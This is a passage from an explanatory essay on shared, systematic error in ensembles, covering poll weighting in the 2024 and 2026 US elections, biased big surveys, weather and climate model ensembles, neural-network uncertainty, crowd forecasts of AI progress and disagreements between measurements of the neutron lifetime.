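One possible source of shared error is a method that pollsters adopted to fix their earlier mistakes. Pollsters weight their samples, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. After 2016 and 2020, many began to weight on party or on how people said they had voted last time. Keeter and Kennedy (2026), in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote*, report that almost 70 percent of national polls did this in 2024, and that the practice has made polls modestly more accurate.

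AAPOR tested the effect of weighting on 2024 samples that pollsters had shared. The unweighted responses overstated the Democratic margin by 8.6 points on average. Weighting on demographic traits cut the error to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote cut it to 3.4. But AAPOR warned that weighting to a past election can make a new poll reflect the old electorate rather than the current one.

One way that weighting polls by recalled vote can introduce a shared error is through false memories. Suppose 1,000 voters split evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024, and 50 of Trump's 500 now support Democrats, giving them a 10-point lead. If 10 of those 50 tell the pollster that they voted for Harris, the sample appears to hold 490 Trump voters and 510 Harris voters. The pollster restores the even split by giving the 490 more weight, which shrinks the Democratic lead to 8.2 points. Every other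 poll that used the same correction would share the error. Before the election, Nuttycombe and Foley estimated in *Total Recall Bias* that false memories were probably taking 2 points from Democrats in a typical national poll, or 1 point on a more cautious estimate.

The second way involves turnout. Trump won by 1.5 points in 2024, counting only votes for the two main candidates. But people who voted in 2026 had favored Harris by about 5 points in 2024, according to a survey of them called The Voter Poll. The survey also found that Harris's voters backed Democrats by 95 points and Trump's backed Republicans by 84. A pollster who weighted likely voters to match the 2024 result would therefore have put the Democratic lead among Harris and Trump voters nearly 6 points too low.

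Morris blames the models that pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote. His evidence comes mainly from his own polls, which he weighted to the 2024 result among all adults, not among likely voters. The respondents who said they would definitely vote had favored Harris by 5.2 points, almost exactly the margin in the real electorate. They supported Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected 14, but his final published poll had Democrats ahead by only 12. Morris concludes that good pollsters reached the right people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote, and that the models relying most on past turnout did worst.

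This is reasonable evidence about one pollster's data, but Morris concedes that the test would miss some kinds of refusal. For example, if Trump voters who had switched sides avoided surveys, the sample's past votes could still look right. He checked for this and found that 9 percent of the Trump voters in his final poll who were sure to vote backed Democrats, compared with 7 percent in The Voter Poll. Both comparisons rely on surveys and on what people say about 2024, which Nuttycombe and Foley found unreliable.

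Kellner gives a different explanation. Polls that published results by age put the Democratic lead among voters under 30 at about 20 points, while a *New York Times* analysis of 25,000 voters put it at 41. Kellner attributes about half the error to this gap and most of the rest to polls underestimating the swing to the Democrats among Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. The two explanations may partly overlap. If likely-voter models removed young Democrats who seldom vote, the young people left in the sample would look too Republican.

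The usual explanation for earlier misses, that one party's supporters refuse to talk to pollsters, fits 2026 badly. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that Democrats were more willing than Republicans to take surveys, which would have made the polls too favorable to Democrats if left uncorrected.

It is still unclear whether the correction for past misses caused the new one. The journalist Neal Rothschild raised the possibility in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026). He noted that the *Washington Post* had warned in October that polls modeled on the 2024 electorate might underestimate Democrats if Trump's voters stayed home. Pew said it was too early to identify the cause. Comparing a polling average with the result shows the size of the shared error but not which step produced it, and several explanations can fit the single error from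 one election. The same method can also help in one year and hurt in another. In 2024, AAPOR found that detailed turnout models were somewhat more accurate than asking people whether they would vote.

Similar methods also make polls agree. In the presidential battleground states, the standard deviation of poll margins within a state fell from 3.5 points in 2016 to 2.3 in 2024. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points among simple random samples of 800 people. Some observers suspected "herding", in which pollsters adjust their results to match their competitors'. AAPOR tested this by comparing each poll with the polls of the week before it and the week after. A copied result should be closer to the earlier polls, but only one firm's results were significantly closer to them. AAPOR instead attributed the agreement to shared methods, and warned that these can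 amplify shared blind spots. Chen (2025), in *Replication Data for: Electoral predictors of polling errors*, found that errors in 6,375 polls of Senate races from 1990 to 2022 also became smaller but more uniform.

### Subtracting past errors

If polls overstated one party's support in the last few elections, a forecaster might subtract that error from the next election's polls. RealClearPolitics, a website that averages polls, did something like this in 2022. Before the 2026 election, Morris tested the idea in his newsletter, Strength In Numbers, on competitive Senate races over 14 election cycles. For each cycle, he subtracted the average polling bias of the previous four cycles from that cycle's polls.

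For polls in August, the adjustment improved the averages in 9 cycles and worsened them in 5. By election day it worsened them in 10 of the 14. In 2022 the past record implied that Senate polls were 3 points too favorable to Democrats, but they turned out to be 3 points too favorable to Republicans. The adjustment would have increased the error in all eight key races and put Republicans ahead in four where the polls had Democrats leading.

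Fourteen cycles are too few to show that subtracting past bias is harmful in general. If the adjustment were as likely to help as to hurt, it would still do worse in at least 10 of 14 cycles about 9 percent of the time. The test does show that past bias is a poor guide to future bias. In the August polls, each point of past lean toward Democrats was associated with 0.57 points of lean in the next cycle, but the standard error was 0.38, so the true relationship could be zero. AAPOR's polling-error figures for the four elections from 2018 to 2024 average 1.7 points too high for Democrats, and subtracting that from the 2026 polls would also have made them worse, increasing their error from 3.5 points to 5.2.

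It is better to use the record of past errors to widen the interval than to move its center. Past elections are a poor guide to the direction of the next shared error but a fairly good guide to its likely size. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend that pollsters add historical bias to their reported margins, and Morris's forecasts simulate errors of the size seen in the past. Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points in an average of 20 polls with 800 respondents each. If random sampling were the only error, the candidate's chance of winning would be more than 99.9 percent. With a typical shared error of 2.8 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5, the chance falls to about 80 percent.

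The shared error also makes the outcomes of different races correlated, just as an unknown failure rate does for valves of one make. A party might lead by 3 points in seven Senate races, with an 80 percent chance of winning each.

| Outcome | Independent errors | One error shared by all seven |
|---|---|---|
| The party wins all seven | 21% | 80% |
| The party loses all seven | 1 in 78,000 | 20% |

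Real races fall between the two columns, because each race also has errors of its own. In late October 2026, Democrats led in seven Republican-held seats, six of them by less than 4 points, and Morris and Marriner wrote that everyone was worried about a uniform miss in the Republicans' favor. The miss instead favored Democrats, who gained nine seats.

Bias affects some uses of polls less than others. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a bias that stays constant cancels when an analyst compares two polls to see whether a candidate is gaining or losing support.

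### The big data paradox

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how misleading a very large survey can be in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Take a population in which a fraction *f* of people answer a survey. Let *R* be 1 for those who answer and 0 for everyone else, and let *Y* be 1 for those who support a candidate and 0 for the others. The average of *R* × *Y* over the whole population is *f* times the survey's average. Subtracting *f* times the population's average leaves the covariance of *R* and *Y*, so the survey's error is that covariance divided by *f*. Since *R* has a standard deviation of √(*f*(1 − *f*)), this becomes

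error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of *Y* and ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and supporting the candidate. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average and chance makes it tiny. In other surveys it can be small and still do great damage.

From a large survey of the 2016 election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump's supporters, meaning they were very slightly less likely to respond or to admit their choice. Suppose that 1 percent of American voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered polls with the same ρ. The formula gives an error of 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people would typically be as accurate. Yet the usual margin of error for 2.3 million responses would be only ±0.07 points. Meng named this the big data paradox, because people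 become more confident in a wrong answer as the data set grows.

The error in American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination could be measured because the government's count of doses gave something close to the true answer. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), by Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined these surveys. One was the survey of 250,000 people mentioned earlier, which recruited Facebook users for the Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Another was the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey. The table shows how far each overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose in May 2021.

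| Survey | Respondents per round | Error (points) | Margin if the sample were random | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 | 17 | ±0.2 | about 8 |
| Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 | ±0.4 | about 12 |

Agencies later revised the official count to correct errors, but even when Bradley and colleagues allowed for a 5 percent error in it, the surveys were still more than 10 points too high. A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, interviewed only about 1,000 people at a time and stayed close to the official count. Ipsos had recruited its panel from randomly chosen home addresses and provided internet access to members who lacked it. The Delphi–Facebook survey reached only Facebook users and did not weight its answers by education or race. The Census Bureau weighted by both, but its survey was still far off because the people who answered differed from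 those who did not in ways the weights missed.

Analysts could not rely on the trend either, because month-to-month changes in the surveys exaggerated how fast Americans were getting vaccinated. Hardly anyone was eligible for a vaccine when the campaign began in December 2020, so the surveys' error started near zero and grew as vaccination spread.

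## Averaging models and forecasters

Like poll aggregators, weather services, climate scientists, machine learning engineers and forecasting tournaments combine many predictions into one. A set of models or model runs combined this way is called an ensemble, and its users often treat the spread among its members as a guide to how wrong the average could be.

### Weather

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried to repeat part of a simulated weather sequence by typing in numbers from an earlier printout. The computer had stored 0.506127, but the printout showed 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. The real atmosphere is also chaotic. If a small error doubles every two days, a temperature error of 0.1 degrees becomes 3.2 degrees after ten days, even if the forecaster's equations are perfect.

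Weather services account for chaos in the atmosphere by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, all consistent with the measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts makes 51 runs. If 15 of them predict frost, the chance of frost is about 30 percent. This uncertainty is epistemic, since the atmosphere has only one state at any moment. But meteorologists know roughly how large their measurement errors are and can sample them.

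If the model's physics is right, the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble. Suppose the members scatter around their average with a standard deviation of *s*. A single run typically misses the real weather by √2 × *s*, the same amount by which two members typically differ. The average of *M* runs typically misses it by *s* × √(1 + 1/*M*), which is 1.05*s* for ten runs and 1.01*s* for fifty. More runs cannot bring this typical error below *s*, because the atmosphere follows one path and averaging cannot identify which. If the physics is right, the spread is therefore a fair measure of the forecast's error.

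But all the runs use the same physics. A model divides the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide or more, and it needs approximate formulas for anything smaller, such as individual clouds. Suppose one of these formulas makes each of 50 runs 1 degree too warm. The spread among them grows with time, but the shared error stays the same.

| Days ahead | Spread of the runs (degrees) | Typical error of the average (degrees) |
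|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The spread is most misleading for tomorrow's forecast, when the runs agree most closely. By the tenth day, chaos has made the runs differ so much that the shared error in their physics is small by comparison. Even a small shared error can matter for a warning. If the runs are all 1 degree too warm and average 1 degree above freezing, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, they give frost a 16 percent chance, while a corrected model would give 50 percent.

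Some weather services account for doubts about the physics by varying the formulas at random between runs or combining models from several centres. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, cite several studies in which combining models made weather and seasonal forecasts more accurate and more reliable. These methods turn some of the shared error into spread, but only the part on which the models differ.

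### Climate

Starting conditions matter little for the average climate of the 2090s. The larger problem is that every climate model is imperfect, so scientists collect models from research centres around the world. Tebaldi and Knutti write in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* that these ensembles sample uncertainty about starting conditions, parameter values and model structure.

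Projections for the 2090s can't be checked yet, but scientists can check how well climate models reproduce the recent past. Knutti and colleagues compared 22 models with observed surface temperatures around the world from 1980 to 1999. They averaged the models in groups of different sizes and calculated each average's typical local error. The error fell considerably as the group grew to about five models and hardly at all beyond ten, levelling off at more than half the error of a single model. With all 22 models, it was two to three times as large as it would have been if their errors had been independent.

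The curve follows the formula for correlated samples, where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. A ρ of 0.3 roughly reproduces the pattern Knutti and colleagues found.

| Models in the average | Error if ρ is 0.3 (one model = 100) | Error if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 66 | 45 |
| 10 | 61 | 32 |
| 22 | 58 | 21 |
| Endless | 55 | 0 |

At this correlation, 22 models are worth three independent ones.

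Models share errors partly because they share limitations. Their grids are too coarse to represent mountains or the cold water that rises along some coasts, and many use similar approximations for the same process. Averaging reduced the largest errors less than the small ones, which suggests that many models misrepresent the same processes. Several models also use the same numerical schemes, parameters and even software components, as Ngnepieba and Ganguly (2010) note in *Towards rigorous mathematical approaches for forecast generation and uncertainty characterization*. In Knutti and colleagues' comparison, the error patterns of two models from one institution could have a correlation as high as 0.9. A simple average counts both models in such a pair, although the second adds little information.

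The few models that best matched observed temperatures beat the average of all 22. But how well a model reproduced past temperatures had almost no correlation with how much warming it projected, so keeping only the best models does little to narrow the projections. When Knutti and colleagues kept the 11 models that best matched a broad set of observations, the spread of projected rainfall changes was nearly the same as for 11 models picked at random.

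Climate scientists have disagreed about what the spread among models means. Some statistical methods treat each model as the truth plus an independent error, so the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of models. Going from 4 models to 21 would more than halve it. Other methods treat each model as a possible future, so the interval stays about as wide as the range of the models. The second approach is safer because the models' errors are strongly correlated, but it still assumes that the truth lies within that range.

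Averaging can also introduce an error that no single model has. Suppose one model projects that the north of a country will lose 20 percent of its rain and the south none, and another projects the reverse. Their average shows the whole country losing 10 percent, which neither model projects, and a planner who prepared for it would underestimate the drought. Knutti and colleagues found that averaging their models made the projected rainfall changes about 30 percent smaller than in the individual models.

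The centre of an ensemble can shift without any change in the climate, as happened with a later generation of climate models. A model's climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues compared 27 of these models and found sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees, with 10 models above 4.5. The main reason for the shift was a change in how the models simulated clouds outside the tropics. Two of the models with the highest sensitivities, Britain's HadGEM3 and UKESM1, use the same atmosphere model.

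In its 2021 assessment of the physical science, the IPCC judged that several of these models warm too much. It used observed warming, the climates of the distant past and the physics of clouds to estimate a sensitivity of about 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4. The plain average of the new models was more than half a degree higher. Earlier IPCC reports had based their temperature projections mainly on the range of the models, but the 2021 report adjusted its projections to fit observed warming and the assessed sensitivity. The IPCC thus corrected the average with information from outside the ensemble.

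### Neural networks

Machine learning engineers often train several copies of a neural network and use the differences between their predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. As mentioned earlier, Jiménez and colleagues found that such networks can all be wrong in the same way. Their experiment used invented data, so they knew the right answer. Each input *x* lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

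*y* = sin(1/(5(*x* + 0.16)³)) + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of *x*². Between 0 and 0.4, the curve swings through more than seven full waves and the data have almost no noise. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. Only about 18 percent of the data points fall in the difficult region.

They trained ten networks on the same data, each from different random starting values. Each network predicted the height of the curve and the size of the noise. The standard method treats the variance among the ten predicted heights as epistemic uncertainty and the average predicted noise variance as aleatory uncertainty. This is the same split as in the nested simulation of the sea wall.

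The ten networks made the same mistake in the difficult region because engineers train networks with regularization, which adds penalties that favour simple curves. The networks' predictions therefore agreed, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low.

The mistake inflated the noise estimate instead, because that estimate includes each network's own errors. At *x* = 0.1, the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If all ten networks missed the curve there by 0.5, their noise estimates would be about 0.5, fifty times too large. An engineer who read the two estimates would conclude that the data were too noisy for collecting more to help, when the networks actually needed more data.

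Even without this bias, the spread would be too small. The ten networks learned from one data set, so any accident of that data set affected them all. Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each. All 200 networks together varied more than ten that shared a data set. Other common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty also underestimated it, including one that trains each network on a random resample of the data. Jiménez and colleagues advise engineers to treat such estimates as lower bounds.

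Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replied that the spread can still be trustworthy in a narrower sense. Suppose ten networks estimate the chance that a medical scan shows a tumour. For one group of scans, all ten give 70 percent. For another group, five give 50 percent and five give 90 percent. Hoarau calls the ensemble epistemically calibrated if the average is right within every such group, so that 70 percent of the scans in each group do show a tumour. Each network's distance from the true frequency then equals the spread, which is zero in the first group and 20 points in the second.

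Hoarau proves that in a calibrated ensemble, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the average already gives. Suppose ten networks all put the chance of a tumour at 70 percent for one group of scans, and disagree but average 70 percent for another. A doctor should put the chance at 70 percent in both groups. The spread can't reveal a bias because a calibrated ensemble has none in Hoarau's sense. Hoarau calls this result complementary to that of Jiménez and colleagues, and the two are compatible because they define bias differently. Hoarau compares the networks with the frequency of tumours in a whole group of scans, while Jiménez and colleagues compare them with the true chance for each scan. Half the scans in the first group might be certain to show a tumour and the other half might have a 40 percent chance. All ten networks would then be off by 30 points on every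 scan, with no spread, and the ensemble would still count as calibrated under Hoarau's definition.

Passing a calibration test on one kind of data also doesn't guarantee passing it on another. In Hoarau's experiments, a Bayesian method that separates two classes with a straight line was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that suited it. On small photographs, where no straight line separates the classes well, it was the second worst of the methods he had designed the test for.

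### Why crowds beat most of their members

Averaging people's guesses works for the same reason as averaging any samples. An exact formula links the crowd's error to the spread of its guesses:

crowd's squared error = average squared error of the members − variance of the guesses

Suppose three people guess 10, 14 and 18, and the truth is 12. Their squared errors are 4, 4 and 36, which average 14.7. The variance of the guesses is 10.7. The difference, 4, is the squared error of their average guess, 14. The average guess never has a larger squared error than the individual guesses have on average, and the gain from averaging is larger when the guesses differ more. But if the truth is 22, the average guess misses by 8 instead of 2, although the guesses and their variance are the same.

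For the same reason, a crowd can beat most of its members and still be badly wrong. Suppose each member's error is a shared error plus an independent one that follows a bell curve. The table shows how many of its members a very large crowd beats.

| Shared error, relative to the spread of the guesses | Members the crowd beats |
|---|---|
| 0 | all |
| 0.25 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 50% |

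However large the shared error grows, about half the members are further out than the average, so the crowd still beats half of them.

Adding members can even make a crowd worse. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent and centred on the truth, a team that large would have averaged most of them out.

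### Shared information

People can share an error even if each of them reasons perfectly. Suppose each member of a crowd estimates the size of a harvest using the same published estimate and a measurement of their own. Both typically miss by 1 unit, so each member sensibly averages the two. Averaging the members' estimates then cancels the errors in their own measurements but leaves half of the published estimate's error.

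| Members | Typical error of the crowd's average | Typical error if someone pooled all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Pooling the evidence does better because it counts the published estimate once instead of once per member.

Averaging probabilities can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a forecast that is too cautious. Suppose ten people start at 50 percent, and each finds evidence that raises their forecast to 70 percent. The average, 70 percent, is right if they all read the same article. But if each found independent evidence, all of it together justifies a forecast above 99.9 percent. The ten forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which answer is right.

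Discussion lets people pool their evidence, but it can also spread mistakes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and generalist forecasters debated threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. They also forecast how much the largest AI training runs would cost. The experts began with much higher estimates than the generalists and lowered them after the discussion, although their initial ones were already too low. Four months of debate did not materially change either side's views on existential threats, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

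### Bias, noise and information

In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Ville Satopää and colleagues split forecasting error into three parts. A forecaster who overestimates the probability of every kind of change by 10 points is biased. One who says 40 percent on Monday and 60 percent on Tuesday, with no news in between, is noisy. A forecaster has information to the extent that they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

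They applied this model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its organizers had found three ways to improve accuracy: brief training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the most accurate participants, whom they called superforecasters. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, a quarter from less bias and a quarter from more information. Reducing noise contributed to the gains from all three methods, even though the training aimed to correct biases.

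This is encouraging because averaging is good at removing noise. But the model estimates one bias for a group of forecasters across all the questions. If a group's forecasts are too low on one topic and too high on another, these errors can cancel in the estimate of bias and count as noise instead, just as the polls' errors averaged out to almost nothing over 608 races. Averaging more members of the group would not remove these errors, because the whole group shares them on each topic.

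### Forecasts of AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides an example. It had 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on the risks in question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these were about AI, and three of the four were about how well AI systems would do on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about when an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

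| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But they all depend on how fast AI improves in general, as the Senate races depended on one national polling error, so the results are better evidence of one large error than of four separate ones. If a single fast-progress scenario produced all four, their joint probability could be as high as 2.3 percent on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6 percent on the experts'.

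The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' median was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and participants' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how high they estimated the long-term risks to be. The tournament therefore gives little reason to trust one group's estimates of those risks over the other's.

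Later forecasts of AI also tended to be too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several with the results. Todd had forecast that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September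 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Forecasters have not always erred in this direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the best 2025 score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 88 percent, but the actual score was 81 percent. Open Philanthropy pooled Metaculus questions about AI progress and found no evidence that the site's forecasts were biased in either direction. The size of the shared error depends on who is in the crowd. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in contests the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin.

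Todd attributes his low forecasts to a doubt many people had in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. He often placed his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but because the new trend continued, every forecast made that way was too low.

### What the spread measures

Murphy and colleagues asked their experts for ranges as well as best guesses, so they could compare each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement among experts. The two each accounted for about half of the total variance in the forecasts. The spread of the best guesses alone therefore leaves out about half of the variance, and the standard deviation of those guesses is about 70 percent of the full figure.

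Neither half includes an error that all the experts share. The panel disagreed a good deal about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of the problems by 2030. According to Todd, AI had already reached 53 percent at the end of 2025. The spread among the members of an ensemble measures how much they disagree, and it is a fair guide to their error only if the real outcome behaves like one more member, as the weather does when a model's physics is right. Otherwise the error can be much larger than the spread.

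## How systematic error is found and reduced

Analysts can find an error shared by all members of an ensemble only by comparing the ensemble with something that does not share the error. The best comparison is with observed outcomes.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day. Suppose a model's temperature forecasts for one town are 1 degree too warm on average, and the daily errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees around that average. The typical error is then √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 degrees. After 30 days, the forecaster averages the 30 errors to estimate the bias, with a standard error of 2/√30, or 0.37 degrees, and subtracts that estimate from later forecasts. The typical error falls to 2.03 degrees, close to the 2.00 that would remain if the forecaster knew the bias exactly.

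A temperature forecaster can estimate bias by averaging errors instead of forecasts, because the random parts of the errors cancel and leave the bias. But the forecaster needs an observed temperature to calculate each error.

The correction also requires the bias to stay the same. If the model is 1 degree too warm in summer and 1 degree too cold in winter, applying the summer correction in winter will make forecasts 2 degrees too cold on average and raise the typical error to 2.83 degrees. Weather services therefore learn corrections from recent weeks or from the same season in earlier years, and rerun new versions of a model on past dates to measure their errors. The corrections are least reliable for extreme heat or cold, because few past days were similar.

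Meteorologists' probabilities of rain match the observed frequencies well. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, attribute this to practice on many similar events with rapid feedback. Feedback is not always enough, since financial analysts also see the results of their forecasts and still overestimate how fast company earnings will grow. Election forecasters get feedback only every two years, and polling error can change direction from one election to the next, so subtracting past errors from polls has worked badly.

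Rare disasters produce too few outcomes to correct estimates of their probability. Suppose analysts put the chance of core damage at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year when it is really 1 in 1,000. A hundred reactors would then average one accident per decade instead of one per century. There would still be a 37 percent chance of no accidents in the first ten years, which is the record the analysts expected. Evidence for the higher rate would come only after an accident, and knowing that at least one had happened in those ten years would favour that rate by less than 7 to 1.

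Even for a rare accident, analysts can check their estimates of the more common events that contribute to it. If a hundred reactors each lose outside power about once in ten years, there will be about ten cases a year, enough to correct the estimated frequency of power loss. But analysts can learn little from those cases about whether they have combined their estimates correctly or left out a possible accident.

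### Measuring the same thing in different ways

When the true value is unknown, scientists can check for systematic error by comparing results from two methods. Repeating a measurement with the same instrument repeats its bias, but an instrument that works on a different principle will probably have a different bias. If the two results differ by more than random error can explain, at least one of them is biased.

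Experimenters also change smaller things, such as the time, the place and the people. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, gives an example from LEP, a particle collider near Geneva. For its first five years, nobody realized that local electric trains were affecting measurements of the Z boson's mass. Better monitoring then showed unexpected variations in the magnetic field, which physicists traced to current leaking from the railway into the collider's vacuum pipe. Bailey warns that such checks cannot expose an error that stays the same under every condition the experimenters change, and that nobody can change everything.

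Systematic errors in measurements of physical constants have often escaped notice. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops move through air. Fifteen years later, his result turned out to be wrong by 0.6 percent, three times its stated standard deviation, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. He used that value for every drop, so averaging over more drops would not have removed the error. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986, reprinted in 2002) gives this example and another from particle physics. Before 1973, six measurements of a quantity that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

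They then counted how often published intervals had missed. Only 2 percent of 98 percent confidence intervals should miss. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7 percent of 306 estimates of particle properties missed. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, 7 to 57 percent missed, with a median of 14 percent. Hammitt and Shlyakhter, summarizing the same work, report that about 10 to 40 percent missed.

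The 2 percent benchmark assumes that the later value is practically exact. If both measurements were equally precise and had correct error bars, the later value would fall outside the earlier one's 98 percent interval about 10 percent of the time. Errors in the later values could therefore partly explain the lower figures, but the higher ones are too large to be explained this way.

Bailey avoided this problem by dividing the gap between each pair of measurements by their combined uncertainty. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The table shows how often two measurements differed by more than two and by more than five combined standard uncertainties.

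| Kind of measurement | More than 2 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

The last row covers cases where several laboratories measured the same thing, such as a mass standard or an archaeological sample, without knowing one another's results. These results disagreed the most, possibly because published results in other fields drift toward the expected answer. But this group also included commercial laboratories and may have been less careful in estimating its error bars.

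### The neutron's lifetime

Outside an atomic nucleus, a neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after about 15 minutes on average. Physicists measure its lifetime in two main ways. In a bottle experiment, they trap very slow neutrons and count how many remain after different times. In a beam experiment, they count the protons that appear as a beam of neutrons passes through a detector, and compare that count with the number of neutrons in the beam.

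The beam and bottle methods of measuring the neutron lifetime are prone to different errors. If neutrons leak out of the bottle, the measured lifetime is too short. If the beam detector misses 1 percent of the protons, the measured lifetime is about 9 seconds too long. CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026) gives the averages as 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds for beams and 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds for bottles. The 10.3-second gap is about five times the combined uncertainty.

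Until the mid-2000s, the two methods of measuring the neutron's lifetime agreed within their error margins. *NEUTRON'S LIFETIME* (2021), a news report in *Nature*, describes how the results separated as the experiments became more precise. Random error had been large enough to hide the disagreement. More data did not remove the bias, but made it visible because the two methods could be compared.

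Collecting more bottle data would add little. If the bottle uncertainty fell from 0.3 seconds to zero, the gap between the methods would grow only from 5.1 to 5.2 combined standard uncertainties. Averaging the methods doesn't help either. The usual weighted average, which gives more weight to precise results, is 878.0 ± 0.3 seconds. This is almost the bottle value, with the same error bar, so it doesn't show the disagreement. A plain average of 883 seconds fits neither method.

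A third method is more useful. Physicists at J-PARC, a research centre in Japan, count the electrons from neutron decays inside a gas-filled chamber. To work out how many neutrons passed through, they count the neutrons captured by a small amount of helium-3 in the same gas. Their result agrees with the bottle experiments and lies 2.3 standard deviations from earlier beam results, according to *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (2026). Helium from the early universe provides another check, because the longer neutrons live, the more helium formed after the Big Bang. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) uses measurements of that helium to estimate a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds, 2.4 standard deviations below the result from beam experiments that count protons.

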